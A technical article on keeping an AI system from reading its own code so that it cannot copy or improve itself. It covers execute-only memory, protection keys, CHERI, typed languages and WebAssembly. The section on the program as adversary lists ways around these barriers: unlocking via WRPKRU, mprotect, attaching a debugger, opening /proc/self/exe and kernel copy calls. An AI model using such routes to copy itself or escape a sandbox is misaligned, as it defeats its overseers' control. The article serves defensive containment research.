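# Denying an AI system read access to its own code: memory protection, typed languages and proof-carrying code

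## The proposal to deny an AI its own code, and the terms it needs

A computer program is a sequence of instructions in a computer's memory, and on most machines a running program can read those instructions as it reads any other data. Designers of processors, programming languages and operating systems have found several ways to let a program run without letting it read its own instructions, mostly for reasons that had little to do with AI. In debates about AI risk, some people propose the same restriction as a safety measure, because an AI system without access to its own code would find it harder to copy itself onto other machines or modify itself to become more capable.

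A short version of the argument appears on LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and the risks of advanced AI, in the replies to a post called *Why AI may not foom*. The post's author saw a decent chance that a self-improving AI would get better smoothly rather than in one sudden leap, which the forum calls "foom". A comment elsewhere on the forum linked to the post on 19 May 2013, so it dates from then or earlier, and the replies are probably from about the same time.

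One participant in the thread worried that an AI no cleverer than a person could still win by copying itself onto many computers, which it could break into or buy with money it earned or stole. A reply, also collected on the forum's page *All of Broolucks's Comments + Replies*, raised some doubts. The AI might need hardware worth millions, and computer defences might be much better by the time it arrived. It would also need access to its source code to copy it, and its makers might never give it that access. Another user, loup-vaillant, objected that a copy requires only the object code, the form of the program that the machine runs, and that ordinary computer viruses already copy theirs.

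Broolucks made the proposal in answer to this objection, accepting that an AI has to read its object code to copy itself but arguing that locking it out "isn't exactly rocket science". The specifications of some programming languages already guarantee that a program cannot read its object code. Type theory and proof theory, which study what one can establish about a program by reasoning about its text, "may very well be able to prove" that a language's implementation conforms to its specification. If the AI is a neural network emulated on conventional hardware, Broolucks considers the risk of it reading itself without permission "basically zilch", a claim that depends on where the network's learned numbers are stored and which programs can read them.

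The comment is a sketch that specifies no language or proof, and its step about conformance is a hope for a research field. But each step makes a claim that can be checked.

### What the barrier should prevent

The worry in the thread was that an AI could copy itself. It would gain computing power with each new machine, and its copies would start with the same goals and beliefs.

A related worry is that a system that can read its own code can improve itself by finding the slow or crude parts and replacing them. Many computers already stop a program from overwriting its own instructions, but that does not prevent self-improvement. A program that can read its instructions can copy them into writable memory, alter the copy and run it, if necessary on a different machine. The barrier therefore has to stop reads as well as writes.

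An AI that can read its own code can also look for errors in it. Engineers often run an untrusted program in a sandbox, an environment that limits what the program can read, change or contact. If the AI's software contains an error that a carefully chosen input would trigger, reading the code is the quickest way to find it, and the AI may be able to use that error to escape the sandbox.

Rob Bensinger, another LessWrong user, suggested to Broolucks that an AI could also use its code to learn about human psychology, since the code descends from something people wrote. Broolucks objected that an AI able to understand English already has a large body of human writing to learn from, and that an AI grown by a process like evolution might contain no human-written code.

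The barrier would matter little to an AI that could write a successor from scratch, but it might delay less capable systems.

### Code, memory and specifications

Programmers write source text, which a compiler translates into object code, the machine instructions that a processor executes. The source line "count = count + 1" may become the three bytes 83 C0 01 on an Intel-compatible processor, if the compiler has put "count" in the EAX register. The difference matters to the dispute above because a program can copy object code without analyzing what it does. Improving the code is harder, since someone has to work out its purpose first, and object code has usually lost the names and comments that made the source readable.

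Memory is a long row of bytes, each with a number called its address. A processor gets bytes from memory in two ways. To run a program, it keeps track of the address of the next instruction, fetches the bytes there and carries them out. This is an instruction fetch. When an instruction needs a value from memory, the processor performs a data read: it copies the bytes at some address into a register, one of its few internal storage slots, where the program can add to them, compare them or send them elsewhere. A program's code is also stored as bytes in memory, so a data read can give the program its own code as information. The proposal is to allow instruction fetches of an AI's code but refuse data reads of it.

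Whether a language can prevent a program from reading its own code depends on the difference between specification and implementation. A specification is a precise statement of what a language, program or machine may and may not do. An implementation is the software or hardware that is supposed to behave that way. A language's specification may contain no operation for looking at a program's instructions, but this only determines what programs in the language mean. On a particular machine, a faulty compiler can still turn a harmless source program into object code that reads anything. Broolucks tries to close this gap by appealing to proof.

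No proof gives a complete guarantee, because every proof rests on assumptions, for instance that the processor works as its manual describes or that the program that checked the proof has no bugs. Security engineers use the term "trusted computing base" for everything that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold. "Trusted" doesn't mean that these components are known to be reliable. A small trusted computing base is better because fewer components can break the guarantee.

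### Lampson's confinement problem

Computer scientists have long studied how to keep information inside a boundary. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who gives private data to a service, a program that someone else wrote and owns. The customer wants the service to do its work without passing the data to the program's owner. If the service gives wrong answers, the customer at least has them as evidence, but a leak usually leaves no trace.

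Lampson listed the ways he could think of for a service to leak data. The service might remember the data until its owner next calls it, write a file for the owner to collect, or send the owner a message. It might encode a few bits in the bill. On a system that refuses to open a file for reading while another program is writing to it, the service can signal a 1 by holding a file open and a 0 by closing it, and a cooperating program can detect which by trying to open the same file. With three such files, one for the data and two to keep the programs in step, the service can send a stream of bits without writing anything. It can also vary how heavily it uses the machine while another program measures the changes in the system's speed. This channel is noisy and may be very slow, but suitable coding makes it reliable as long as the effect on speed isn't zero.

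He sorted these routes into storage channels, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels, which were not meant to carry information at all. His example of the last is the load on the machine.

Lampson's strictest remedy was total isolation: a confined program keeps no memory between calls and calls no other program. He thought this impractical, since even routine requests to the operating system can leak information. He therefore allowed a confined program to call others if each was either confined or trusted. The operating system's supervisor cannot itself be confined, so the customer has to trust it, which makes it an early form of the trusted computing base. For the legitimate and covert channels, the customer decides what may go into them and the supervisor enforces the decision, if necessary by slowing the program down or making pointless disk accesses. Lampson conceded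 that this could be inefficient, and that no rigorous method was likely to find every channel in even a moderately complex system.

Denying an AI access to its own code reverses Lampson's problem. He worried that a program would leak a secret to the outside, whereas here the code is the secret and the AI that runs on it must not learn it. Blocking data reads closes one channel, but as in Lampson's problem, there may be others that nobody thought to list.

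### Noninterference as the goal

A more demanding goal would cover every route, including those nobody has listed. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) supplied the standard definition, noninterference. According to SRI, the research institute where the theory originated, one part of a system does not interfere with another if nothing it does can influence the outputs the other later receives. For a secret, this means that changing it never changes what an observer sees.

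The secret is usually a user's data. Applying the definition to a program's own instructions requires treating the code as something that can vary, like an input. McLean concluded in *Security Models and Information Flow* that models in the noninterference family must count programs as explicit inputs to a system to handle cause and effect properly.

Let c1 and c2 be two pieces of object code, let x be everything the program receives from outside, and let Out(c, x) be what an observer sees when the machine runs code c on input x. The requirement is then:

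If c1 and c2 behave alike, then Out(c1, x) = Out(c2, x) for every input x.

This applies the 1982 definition and is not a formula from the paper. The condition "behave alike" is needed because different programs should give different outputs. A chess program and a payroll program have different code and print different things, but that difference in output is not a leak. The comparison must be between versions of the same program, such as two compilers' translations of one source text.

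"Behave alike" must also refer to the specification, while Out refers to the real machine. If both referred to the machine, the requirement would be true by definition and rule out nothing. Suppose the two compilers choose different instructions for the same source program, and the program uses some trick to print the first byte of its own code. The two versions are equivalent under the specification, but they may print different numbers on the machine, and that difference is the leak.

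The requirement deliberately allows a program to learn about itself by watching its own behaviour, because both versions behave the same way. It also allows someone to supply a copy of the code as part of x, since both versions receive the same copy and the equation can still hold. Noninterference in this form covers only what passes from the running code to the program. Anything that arrives another way, such as from a colleague or a poorly secured file system, has to be dealt with separately.

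The requirement is stricter if Out includes timing. Suppose c2 is c1 with a thousand do-nothing instructions added. The two versions have the same Out if it consists only of the values the program prints, but not if it also includes when each value appears, and a program with access to a clock could tell which version it was. Hardly any two different pieces of object code run in exactly the same time, so a designer who counts timing has to take away the clock, pad every operation to a fixed duration or accept some leakage. Each option has drawbacks. Lecture slides from Portland State University (2007) quote a 1975 paper by Lipner, who called time a difficult problem and wrote that closing the covert channel "seems to impose a direct and unreasonable performance penalty". A proof that leaves out timing can still be correct and useful, but it proves less than the word "noninterference" suggests.

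Proving that an implementation does only what its specification allows is also not enough. *Mathematical Models of Computer Security* points out that security properties tend not to survive the usual step-by-step development from specification to working system, though properties of the form "the system never does such-and-such" can. Suppose a language's specification lets a variable hold any value until the program first assigns one. A compiler that always puts zero there conforms, but so does one that exposes the program's own code by leaving four bytes of it there. The specification itself therefore has to exclude the leak.

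### One load instruction

The barriers are easier to compare using a small example program whose code occupies addresses 0x1000 to 0x1FFF and whose data occupies addresses 0x8000 to 0x8FFF. The prefix 0x marks a number in base sixteen, the usual notation for addresses. Each region holds 4,096 bytes. One instruction in the code loads four bytes from the address in register r.

When r is 0x8010, this is an ordinary read of the program's data. When r is 0x1234, the same instruction loads four bytes of the program's own code, starting 564 bytes in. The load stays inside the data region only if r is between 0x8000 and 0x8FFC. From 0x8FFD upwards, the last of the four bytes falls past the end.

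r can take the value 0x1234 even if that address is not written anywhere in the program. Suppose the data region begins with a table of four-byte numbers, with entry i at the address 0x8000 + 4i. Entry 5 is at 0x8014, and setting i to −7,027 gives 0x1234, even though the table has no such entry. An AI that could choose i freely could read all of its code with only 1,024 loads.

Several methods could ensure that the program never reads address 0x1234 through r. The processor could block the load. The language could reject the index or give the program no way to form the address. A compiler could insert a check just before the load, or someone could prove that no input makes r equal 0x1234.

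## Execute-only memory: code the processor runs but will not show

A processor can block the load from address 0x1234 if the operating system can mark the program's code as execute-only memory, which can be run but not read. The ordinary page tables of Intel and AMD processors have no setting for this, so designers have had to get the same effect in other ways.

### How a processor checks the load

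The addresses in a program are virtual. For each program, the kernel, the core of the operating system, keeps a page table that maps virtual addresses to physical addresses, the actual locations in the memory chips. The table has one entry per page, and a page is usually 4,096 bytes, so the example program's code fills page 1 and its data fills page 8. For a load from 0x1234, the processor splits the address into page 1 and offset 0x234, then looks up the entry for page 1. If that entry points to physical page 0x7C, the bytes are at physical address 0x7C234. The processor reads them only if the permission bits in the same entry allow it.

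On x86-64, the 64-bit design that Intel and AMD share, four bits control how a program may use a page. "Present" means that the page is in memory, "user" that ordinary programs may use it, "writable" that they may store to it, and "no-execute" that they may not run it. For a code page, a kernel normally sets the first two and clears the others. If the program jumps to address 0x1234 in that page, the processor fetches the instruction because "no-execute" is clear. If the program tries to store a value there, the processor raises a fault because "writable" is clear, which stops the instruction and passes control to the kernel. No separate bit controls loads. *Cabin* (Mei, Xia and colleagues, 2024) points out that an x86 page can be writable or not, but it always stays readable.

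Clearing the "present" bit would stop the load, but it would also stop the program from running. XnR, a research prototype from 2014, used this bit anyway. It marked code pages as absent, so the kernel got a fault when the program touched one and could refuse the access if it was a read (Luo, Ming and colleagues, 2025, *Retrofitting XoM for Stripped Binaries without Embedded Data Relocation*). Taking a fault for every instruction would have been far too slow, so XnR kept several code pages present at a time, and the program could read those.

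### Writable or executable, but not both

Most operating systems already enforce a different restriction, called W^X, under which a page of memory may be writable or executable but not both. *RFC-0159* (2022), a design document for Google's Fuchsia operating system, dates the rule's arrival in the security-focused OpenBSD to 2003. W^X defeats an old attack in which someone sends a program an overlong input containing machine instructions, and a bug makes the program store them in its data and jump to them. Under W^X, the jump causes a fault because the data page isn't executable.

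The x86 bits can enforce this rule by making the example program's code page executable but not writable, and its data page writable but not executable. With these settings, the load from 0x1234 still succeeds.

W^X doesn't stop a program from running an altered copy of its code either, because the program can write the copy to a data page and then have the kernel make that page executable instead of writable. Many systems permit this because just-in-time compilers, which produce machine code while a program runs, have a legitimate need to do the same.

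Attackers adapted to W^X by reusing the program's existing code. They look for short runs of instructions that end in a return, known as gadgets, and use a bug to make the program execute them in an order they choose. Defenders responded by shuffling the code in memory so that attackers couldn't know where the gadgets were. But if another bug lets an attacker read the program's memory, they can scan the shuffled code and chain gadgets together on the spot. This attack, JIT-ROP, is the main reason researchers returned to execute-only memory as a way to hide the code's layout from outsiders.

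### Four ways to remove read permission

A 64-bit Arm processor can make memory execute-only with its ordinary page tables. Each entry has four permission bits, two of which control whether the program and the kernel may execute the page. The other two control whether the page is read-only and whether the program may access it as data. If the kernel lets the program execute page 1 but denies it data access, an instruction fetch from 0x1234 works, but a data load from the same address faults.

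Siguza (2020) observes in *PAN* that controlling read, write and execute access separately for the program and the kernel would take six permission bits. Arm uses four, and none of them removes the kernel's read access, so the kernel can still read a page that the program can only execute.

On Intel processors, designers can make memory execute-only by using the hardware support for virtual machines. A virtual machine has its own kernel, whose page tables produce addresses that only look physical. The processor translates these a second time, using extended page tables that belong to the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machine. Entries in these extended tables have separate bits for reading, writing and executing.

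*Touch but don't look*, a 2019 talk by the Intel engineer Edgecombe, described a way to let the inner kernel mark pages as execute-only. The hypervisor maps all of the virtual machine's memory twice, once with every permission and once as execute-only. The two mappings differ only in the top bit of the address. The hypervisor reports addresses to the inner kernel as one bit shorter than they are, which frees the top bit to serve as an execute-only bit. To protect the example program, the kernel sets this bit in the entry for page 1, and the second translation then leads to the same bytes without permission to read them. Edgecombe measured how fast a machine compiled the Linux kernel and got a score of 3,476 without the feature and 3,490 with it, where higher is better. He attributed the difference to noise.

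Intel's memory protection keys can make code execute-only without a virtual machine. The Linux kernel documentation's *Memory Protection Keys* explains that four bits in each page-table entry hold a key number, which gives 16 possible keys. The PKRU register holds two bits for each key: one forbids all data access to pages with that key, and the other forbids only writes. The processor applies these bits to loads and stores but ignores them for instruction fetches. A kernel can therefore assign key 5 to a page of code, forbid data access for that key, and leave the page executable.

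Protection keys are fast because a program can change a permission by writing to a register, without changing the page tables or calling the kernel. The write takes fewer than 20 processor cycles, according to Luo and colleagues. Any program may execute WRPKRU, the instruction that writes the register. Arm's newer version of protection keys also has a register that programs can write.

CHERI, a processor design from SRI and the University of Cambridge, attaches permissions to pointers instead of pages. Each pointer is a capability, which consists of an address, bounds, a set of permissions and a hidden tag that marks it as genuine. Every load requires a capability with load permission, and every instruction fetch requires one with execute permission. A program can narrow a capability's bounds or remove some of its permissions, but it can't add any. If the program tampers with a capability's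 bytes in memory, the processor clears the tag.

The example program would start with two capabilities, one for 0x1000 to 0x1FFF that allows execution but not loads, and one for 0x8000 to 0x8FFF that allows loads and stores. A load from 0x1234 would fail with either, because the address is outside the data capability's bounds and the code capability doesn't permit loads. The program has no instruction that would turn either into a capability to read its code, though the kernel could still give it such a capability.

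### From Multics to OpenBSD

Execute-only memory is older than any of this hardware. The time-sharing system Multics had it as early as 1967, according to Luo and colleagues. Operating systems then mostly did without it until JIT-ROP made reading code a common step in attacks.

Linux added execute-only pages for 64-bit Arm processors in version 4.9, according to a bug report on Launchpad. In February 2016, the Linux developer Dave Hansen sent a patch that used protection keys to do the same on x86. In 2019, Android 10 made the code of its own 64-bit Arm programs execute-only by default, but Android 11 withdrew the feature a year later.

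The withdrawal happened because execute-only memory weakened a different protection, Privileged Access Never (PAN), which makes an Arm processor raise a fault when the kernel touches a program's memory by accident. Attackers who have found a bug in the kernel often try to cause such an access, because they can put misleading data in a program's memory and have the kernel act on it. The processor identified a program's pages by checking whether the program could read them. A program can't read an execute-only page, so the processor treated such a page as the kernel's and raised no fault when the kernel touched it.

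Siguza found the flaw in October 2018 and published it in January 2020, the day after Linux removed execute-only pages on Arm because of it. The developers had to choose between hiding a program's code from the program and protecting the kernel from the program's data, and they chose to protect the kernel. That makes sense even if the goal is to hide an AI's code, because an AI that takes over the kernel can read everything.

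Arm then corrected the check to also account for whether the program can execute the page. *arm64: Support Enhanced PAN* (Murzin, 2020) proposed patches in November 2020 that brought execute-only pages back to Linux on processors with the correction, and Linux adopted the change in March 2021. On older processors, a program that requests an execute-only page from the patched system gets a readable one, with no error reported. Android's developers planned to bring the feature back once enough devices had the new hardware, but Fuchsia's document, written in 2022, gives no date.

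Under Fuchsia's plan, the compiler would mark code as execute-only straight away, and the kernel would start enforcing this when suitable processors arrived. Until then, the program loader makes the code readable.

OpenBSD has gone furthest among the open systems. Version 7.3 made execute-only code the default on x86-64, 64-bit Arm and several other processors, according to its change list. OpenBSD slides from 2023 describe Apple's iOS as execute-only too. *Execute only memory*, a page on isopenbsdsecu.re, a site that reviews OpenBSD's defences, reports that the PlayStation 5 uses its own hypervisor to make code execute-only.

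### Data among the instructions

Compatibility problems have slowed adoption as much as hardware limitations have. Many programs store data within their code and read it as they run, so they crash if the kernel makes all of that memory unreadable.

A compiler may put data in a code page because a constant is too long to fit in one instruction. For example, if a function returns the number 0x12345678, a compiler for 32-bit Arm may store the number just after the function and have the function load it from there. That load is a data read from a code page. A compiler for 64-bit Arm usually builds the number with two instructions, one that contains 0x5678 and one that puts 0x1234 in the upper half, so the processor gets the number by fetching the instructions.

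Programmers who have the source code can often fix the problem by recompiling. Shen, Dharsee and Criswell (2020), in *Fast Execute-Only Memory for Embedded Systems*, changed a compiler to build constants in this way and to replace tables of jump destinations with jump instructions. The code grew by 5.89% and ran 0.33% slower on average. But a compiler can't rewrite handwritten assembly, and many companies sell programs without the source. Luo and colleagues found 172,058 bytes of data in the code section of OpenSSL 1.1.1q, a widely used encryption library with a lot of handwritten assembly.

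PXoM allows data to be mixed in with the code. Before the program runs, a tool follows every path it can find from one instruction to the next. Whatever it reaches must be code, and it lists everything else as possible data. The kernel then loads the program and uses a protection key to make its code pages unreadable. When the program tries to read from one of these pages, the processor raises a fault and the kernel looks up the address in the list. If the address is listed, the kernel makes the page readable, lets the program execute the single instruction that attempted the read, and then removes the permission. Otherwise it ends the program.

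A permitted read is expensive, because handling the fault takes about three times as long as usual. But such reads are rare, even in OpenSSL, which does roughly one for every seven million instructions. The average slowdown ranged from 0.22% for database queries to 0.82% for OpenSSL. The paper compares PXoM with nine earlier systems:

| System | How it deals with reads of code | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
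| PXoM | memory protection keys | 0.36% |
| NORAX | Arm page permissions | 1.2% |
| HideM | separate address translation for code and data | 1.4% |
| Readactor | Intel extended page tables | 2.8% |
| NEAR | lets reads succeed but destroys the code | 5.7% |
| LR2 | extra instructions that check each load | 6.6% |
| uXOM | load instructions with fewer privileges | 7.3% |
| XnR | marks code pages as absent | 8.4% |
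| SECRET | software checks | 14.4% |
| Heisenbyte | lets reads succeed but destroys the code | 18.3% |

The ranking is uncertain because Luo and colleagues took the figures for earlier systems from the original papers, which used different processors and test programs. They could not rerun those systems because none of the developers had released their tools. An appendix to the PXoM paper gives slowdowns of 2.2% for XnR and 5.8% for Readactor, which reverses their order. Still, the systems that rely on hardware permissions mostly slow programs by a few percent or less, so speed is no longer a strong reason to leave code readable.

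PXoM's list inevitably includes some code that the tool failed to recognise. On average, PXoM protected 97.07% of the code in the open-source programs tested, and the readable pieces were about 31 bytes long. These pieces are of little use to an attacker looking for gadgets, since the researchers found only about seven usable ones per program, scattered among hundreds of pieces. PXoM still does not achieve noninterference, because almost 3% of the code stays readable.

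Heisenbyte and NEAR show the difference in goals even more clearly, because they let an attacker read a gadget but stop the attacker from using it afterwards. When a program reads from a code page under Heisenbyte, it gets the correct bytes from a spare copy, while the system overwrites those bytes in the copy that runs. An AI that wanted to copy itself to another machine could collect its code this way, as long as it had a plan for when the running copy broke.

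### When the program is the adversary

These systems assume an outside attacker and what Shen and colleagues call a "buggy but unmalicious application". When the aim is to deny an AI its own code, the program itself may be the attacker. It doesn't need to exploit a bug to run a few gadgets, because it can already execute its own instructions and make system calls.

A program can start by requesting read permission for its own code. On Unix-like systems, it changes the permissions of its pages with the mprotect call. The Android Open Source Project's *Execute-only memory (XOM) for AArch64 binaries* recommends that developers whose programs need to inspect their own code use mprotect to make it readable, then remove the permission after reading it. Fuchsia's plan also lets a program add read permission to its code pages. This does little harm if the program itself is trustworthy, since an outsider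 who could make it call mprotect would already have considerable control over it.

OpenBSD can refuse the request. *More on mimmutable*, a message by OpenBSD's founder (de Raadt, 2022), describes the system call mimmutable, which permanently fixes the permissions of a set of pages. Later attempts to change, replace or remove the pages fail with an error. A process listing in slides by OpenBSD (2023) shows program code that is both execute-only and immutable. If the processor's page tables enforce execute-only access, as they do on Arm, the program can't undo either property.

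Protection keys are weaker because the program itself can change the PKRU register, by putting suitable values in three other registers and executing WRPKRU. A hostile program can include this instruction in its own code. An outsider who has to assemble the sequence from gadgets would struggle, because the instruction is rare. Luo and colleagues found its three bytes only 26 times in about 20 gigabytes of programs, and never in the parts that PXoM leaves readable.

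OpenBSD uses protection keys on x86-64, and de Raadt acknowledged the problem in January 2023. He answered that the kernel resets the register at every system call, fault or interrupt, and that an attacker able to execute WRPKRU and then do something else would already have enough power not to bother. According to isopenbsdsecu.re, he later described a stricter version in which the kernel ends any program whose register has changed.

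Neither version would stop a program written to read its own code. The example program needs 1,024 loads to copy all its code, which takes a few microseconds, while clock interrupts are usually milliseconds apart. It could unlock the page, copy the code and lock the page again before calling the kernel, which would find the register unchanged. Keys would stop a hostile program only if the loader made sure that the program's executable memory contained no instruction that can write the register, and the kernel prevented the program from creating one later.

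A program can also get the kernel to read its code for it. It could ask the kernel to write 4,096 bytes of code, starting at address 0x1000, to a file, and then read the copy from the file. Android warns that this may work on some older Arm processors, or if a particular kernel option is off. OpenBSD's kernel refuses to copy from the main program and certain libraries. On Linux, the kernel normally applies a program's protection keys when it acts for that program. According to the Linux kernel documentation, however, separate kernel threads, such as those of the fast input and output system io_uring, use a default setting instead of the program's own.

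Debugging tools need to read code, so operating systems provide calls that let them. The Unix call is ptrace, which de Raadt named as a way around execute-only memory. Fuchsia's equivalent ignores page permissions and checks only whether the caller has the right kind of access to the process. A hostile program might start a second program that attaches to it as a debugger, reads its code and passes the code back.

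A program normally starts from a file that contains its object code, and opening that file may be the easiest way for the program to read its own code. On Linux, the path /proc/self/exe leads every program to its own file. Execute-only memory does not prevent ordinary file reads.

### What an outside authority has to lock

The kernel, or something beneath it, has to control each of these routes without relying on the program. It must deny requests to add read permission to the code pages or to map the same physical memory at a second address where the program can read it. It must also disable debugging calls for the program and anything the program can start, and enforce the execute-only setting in every system call that copies memory.

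The program's files also need protection. Unix-like systems can give a user permission to execute a file but not to read it. The kernel then loads the program but does not let it read the file. The file must belong to a different user from the one running the program, since an owner could restore read permission. Shared libraries are harder to protect because the code that loads them usually runs inside the program and has to read them. The designer can avoid this by building the libraries into the main file. The source text, backups, installation packages and copies on other machines need their own protection.

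*Cabin* moves the memory permissions out of the program's reach. It uses a virtual-machine feature of AMD processors, a separate table that sets read, write and execute permissions independently for each page at each of four privilege levels. Mei and colleagues run an untrusted program at a lower level, while the operating system at the highest level controls the table. The program cannot edit the table or bypass it with WRPKRU. A small additional kernel sits between the program and the operating system and can filter the program's system calls. This slowed two sets of test programs by about 5% and 10%. The design assumes that both kernels are trustworthy and that the hardware works as documented, and it does not address side channels.

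In Edgecombe's arrangement, the inner kernel, not the hypervisor, chooses between the readable and the execute-only copy of each page, so a program that took over that kernel could switch to the readable one. To guard against this, the hypervisor would have to remove the readable copy.

Some microcontrollers enforce the rule in hardware. *What is eXecute-Only-Memory (XOM)?* (Yiu, 2017) describes Arm chips with a filter between the processor and part of the memory. A signal marks each request as an instruction fetch or a data access, and the filter returns zeros for data accesses. The filter is meant to let other companies add software to a chip without being able to steal its firmware, so here the adversary does run its own code on the processor. The filter also blocks debuggers. The protection works only if other devices that can access memory label their requests correctly and caches do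 not return instructions as data. Yiu advises against relying on it alone, partly because someone can step through the protected code and guess the instructions from their effects.

Shen and colleagues worked with microcontrollers that have no execute-only setting, so they used a debugging unit that raises an exception when the processor reads from a chosen range of addresses. A program could turn this unit off with a few store instructions, because the unit's control registers are at ordinary memory addresses and programs on such chips usually run with full privileges. To prevent this, the researchers either ran the program with fewer privileges or used part of the debugging unit to guard the registers. On their test board, the second option cut the amount of code they could protect from 128 to 64 kilobytes.

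An authority also has to check that the machine enforces the barrier. The label in a program's file doesn't prove it, because a loader may give a page more permissions than the file requests, and several systems do so silently when the processor doesn't support execute-only memory. A direct test is to run a program that attempts the load from 0x1234 and confirm that the load faults. The same program can then try to read the code by changing the page's permissions with mprotect, using a system call that copies memory, attaching a debugger or opening its own file.

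## Typed languages in which a program cannot inspect its code

A processor or kernel can refuse a load from address 0x1234 only when the program attempts it. A programming language can prevent the load earlier by giving the programmer no way to write it. If no expression in the language stands for a function's instructions, a correct compiler never has to translate one. Broolucks meant this kind of guarantee when claiming that some specifications already stop a program from reading its object code, but did not name a language. A one-line function is enough to show how widely languages differ here.

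### One function in four languages

Python lets a program inspect almost everything about its own code. The function below doubles a number, and the last line prints the instructions that Python's standard interpreter runs for it.

```
def double(n):
    return n + n

print(double.__code__.co_code.hex(" "))
```

Under Python 3.8 the output is 7c 00 7c 00 17 00 53 00. The pair 7c 00 fetches n and appears once for each time the function uses it. Then 17 00 adds the two values and 53 00 returns the sum. These bytes are bytecode, which is run by the interpreter instead of directly by the processor, but a program can copy itself with them just as well. It can save the function's code to a file, send it to another machine with the same version of Python and run it there. The program can also replace the function's instructions while running. If the source file is still on the machine, Python's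 standard library will return the source text too.

In JavaScript, the expression String(double) returns the source text of the function double, including comments. The language has no way to show the object code that a browser's compiler makes from that text. The claim that a program cannot read its object code is therefore literally true of JavaScript, but the program can still read its source text, which is more useful for self-improvement. A rule against self-inspection has to cover source text and bytecode as well as object code.

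Standard ML, a language from the 1980s, hides all of them. The same function is:

```
fun double n = n + n
```

The compiler infers the type int -> int for double, meaning it takes an integer and returns one. A program can apply a value of this type to an integer, pass it to another function or store it in a list, but it has no operation that turns the function into text or bytes. It also can't compare two functions for equality, because the type checker rejects the comparison. *SpecTec has been adopted* (Rossberg, 2025) calls the 1990 *Definition of Standard ML* the first comprehensive formal definition of a general-purpose language of realistic size. A reader can check from its rules that a program can use a function's body only by running it.

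C is harder to classify. A C programmer can write (unsigned char *)double to treat the function's address as the address of data. The C standard defines conversions between function pointer types and between data pointer types, but not from a function pointer to a data pointer. Most compilers accept the conversion anyway, and on an ordinary machine the program can then read the function's object code byte by byte. The standard also leaves the result of looking up table entry −7,027 in the earlier example undefined, and a typical compiler emits the load. C's rules define what programmers can rely on, but they do little to restrain a program whose author wants to break them.

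### No term can recover its own text

Standard ML lacks Python's operation for inspecting a program's code. In the lambda calculus, the small mathematical language that Standard ML and its relatives draw on, a programmer cannot build that operation from the ones the language does have.

Everything in the lambda calculus is a function. A term is a variable, a function, or one term applied to another. For example, λx.x is the function that returns its argument unchanged. Computation replaces an applied function with its body, substituting the argument for the variable. Each replacement is called a reduction, and a term that cannot be reduced further is in normal form.

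Write code(M) for a term in normal form that describes the text of M, for example by a number, so that different texts have different codes. Suppose there were a term Q that could recover the text of any term, so that Q M always reduced to code(M). Let I be λx.x. The term I I, which applies I to itself, reduces to I. There are now two ways to compute Q (I I):

1. By the assumption about Q, it reduces to code(I I).
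2. Reducing the argument first gives Q I, which by the same assumption reduces to code(I).

But a term of the lambda calculus has at most one normal form, whatever the order of the reductions, so code(I I) and code(I) would have to be the same. They describe different texts, so no such Q exists.

A single term can do the opposite: it takes code(M) and behaves like M, for any M without free variables, so a program can run code it receives as data. The argument excludes a general method for a program to recover the text of any running function it is given. A language designer would have to add such a method as a new primitive. Somebody can still build a program around a copy of its own text.

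### What inspection does to equivalence

Adding that primitive makes far fewer programs equivalent. A Standard ML compiler may replace n + n with 2 * n, because both expressions give the same result for every integer n, except when the double is too large, in which case both fail. No surrounding program can detect which version it contains. In Python, a surrounding program can distinguish the two versions by comparing their bytecode.

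Two terms, or pieces of program, are contextually equivalent when no surrounding program can distinguish them. *More about equality (graduate only)*, a University of Notre Dame course page, defines a context as a complete program with one hole anywhere in it. To compare two terms, one puts each in the hole of every possible context and looks for a difference in what happens.

Wand (1998), in *The Theory of Fexprs is Trivial*, examined how this relation changes when the lambda calculus gains fexprs, an old feature of the programming language Lisp. A fexpr receives the text of its argument, rather than the value an ordinary function would receive, and can take that text apart without having to run it. Wand proved that two terms in the extended calculus are contextually equivalent only if they are identical apart from the names of their bound variables. For example, a fexpr that checks whether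 its argument begins with a plus sign can distinguish n + n from 2 * n. A compiler for such a language can therefore no longer simplify an expression unless it can establish that no fexpr will inspect it.

Wand presented the result as an extension of an observation by Albert Meyer about "quote" and "eval", which turn program text into data and run data as a program. DAY (2012), in the newsgroup post *Is contextual equivalence of a language with quote and eval, like Scheme*, doubted whether Meyer's text supported this. In Scheme, a dialect of Lisp, quote works only on text that a programmer wrote inside the quotation, so a program that receives a finished function as an argument can't use quote to recover the function's text. Even a language with fexprs can seal the values a program computes, including its functions. Wand's theorem concerns the text that a program hands over before running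 it.

The theorem also shows how inspection could make the noninterference requirement ineffective. The requirement applies only to versions of a program that behave alike under the specification. If the specification allows a program to print its own text, two versions with different texts no longer behave alike, so the program could print all of its code without violating the requirement. Noninterference protects code only if the language already treats versions with different texts as the same program.

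### WebAssembly's separate code and memory

Standard ML hides its functions behind high-level types, but most software that has to run fast ends up in a form closer to machine code. WebAssembly is a low-level language that also hides code. Compilers produce this compact format from C, C++, Rust and other languages, and a program called an engine translates it into object code for the processor at hand. *Everything Old is New Again*, by Lehmann, Kinder and Pradel, dates WebAssembly's announcement to 2015 and its arrival in all major browsers to 2017. Websites use it to run code that the visitor has no reason to trust.

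A WebAssembly program comes as a module, which contains functions, global variables, a table for indirect function calls and a linear memory, one long array of bytes. The doubling function looks like this in the text form of the language:

```
(func $double (param $n i32) (result i32)
  local.get $n
  local.get $n
  i32.add)
```

The type i32 is a 32-bit integer. The function pushes n onto a stack twice, and i32.add replaces the top two values with their sum. The module's file stores the body as the bytes 20 00 20 00 6a 0b. Anyone with the file can read them as easily as Python's, but the running program has no instruction that reads them.

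The language is small enough that a person can go through every instruction and look for one that reads code. Watt (2018), in *Mechanising and Verifying the WebAssembly Specification*, counted 171 instruction codes in the draft standard, which are variants of 28 abstract operations. Later versions have added many more instructions, so this check takes longer now.

A module refers to functions by index. An instruction may call function 3, but the number 3 contains no information about the function's instructions or their location. In an indirect call, the program chooses the function as it runs by supplying a position in a table of functions. The engine checks that this position exists and holds a function of the expected type.

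A C program can try to read its own code by converting a function pointer to a data pointer and reading from it. When a compiler translates C to WebAssembly, a function pointer becomes a position in the table, such as 3. The same read then returns byte 3 of linear memory, which has nothing to do with the function.

The engine also keeps the call stack out of the program's reach, so a WebAssembly program can't read its return addresses and find out where its code is, as a program can on most processors. Its simple local variables are also outside linear memory, and the program accesses them by index. But if the source program takes a variable's address, the compiler has to put that variable in linear memory.

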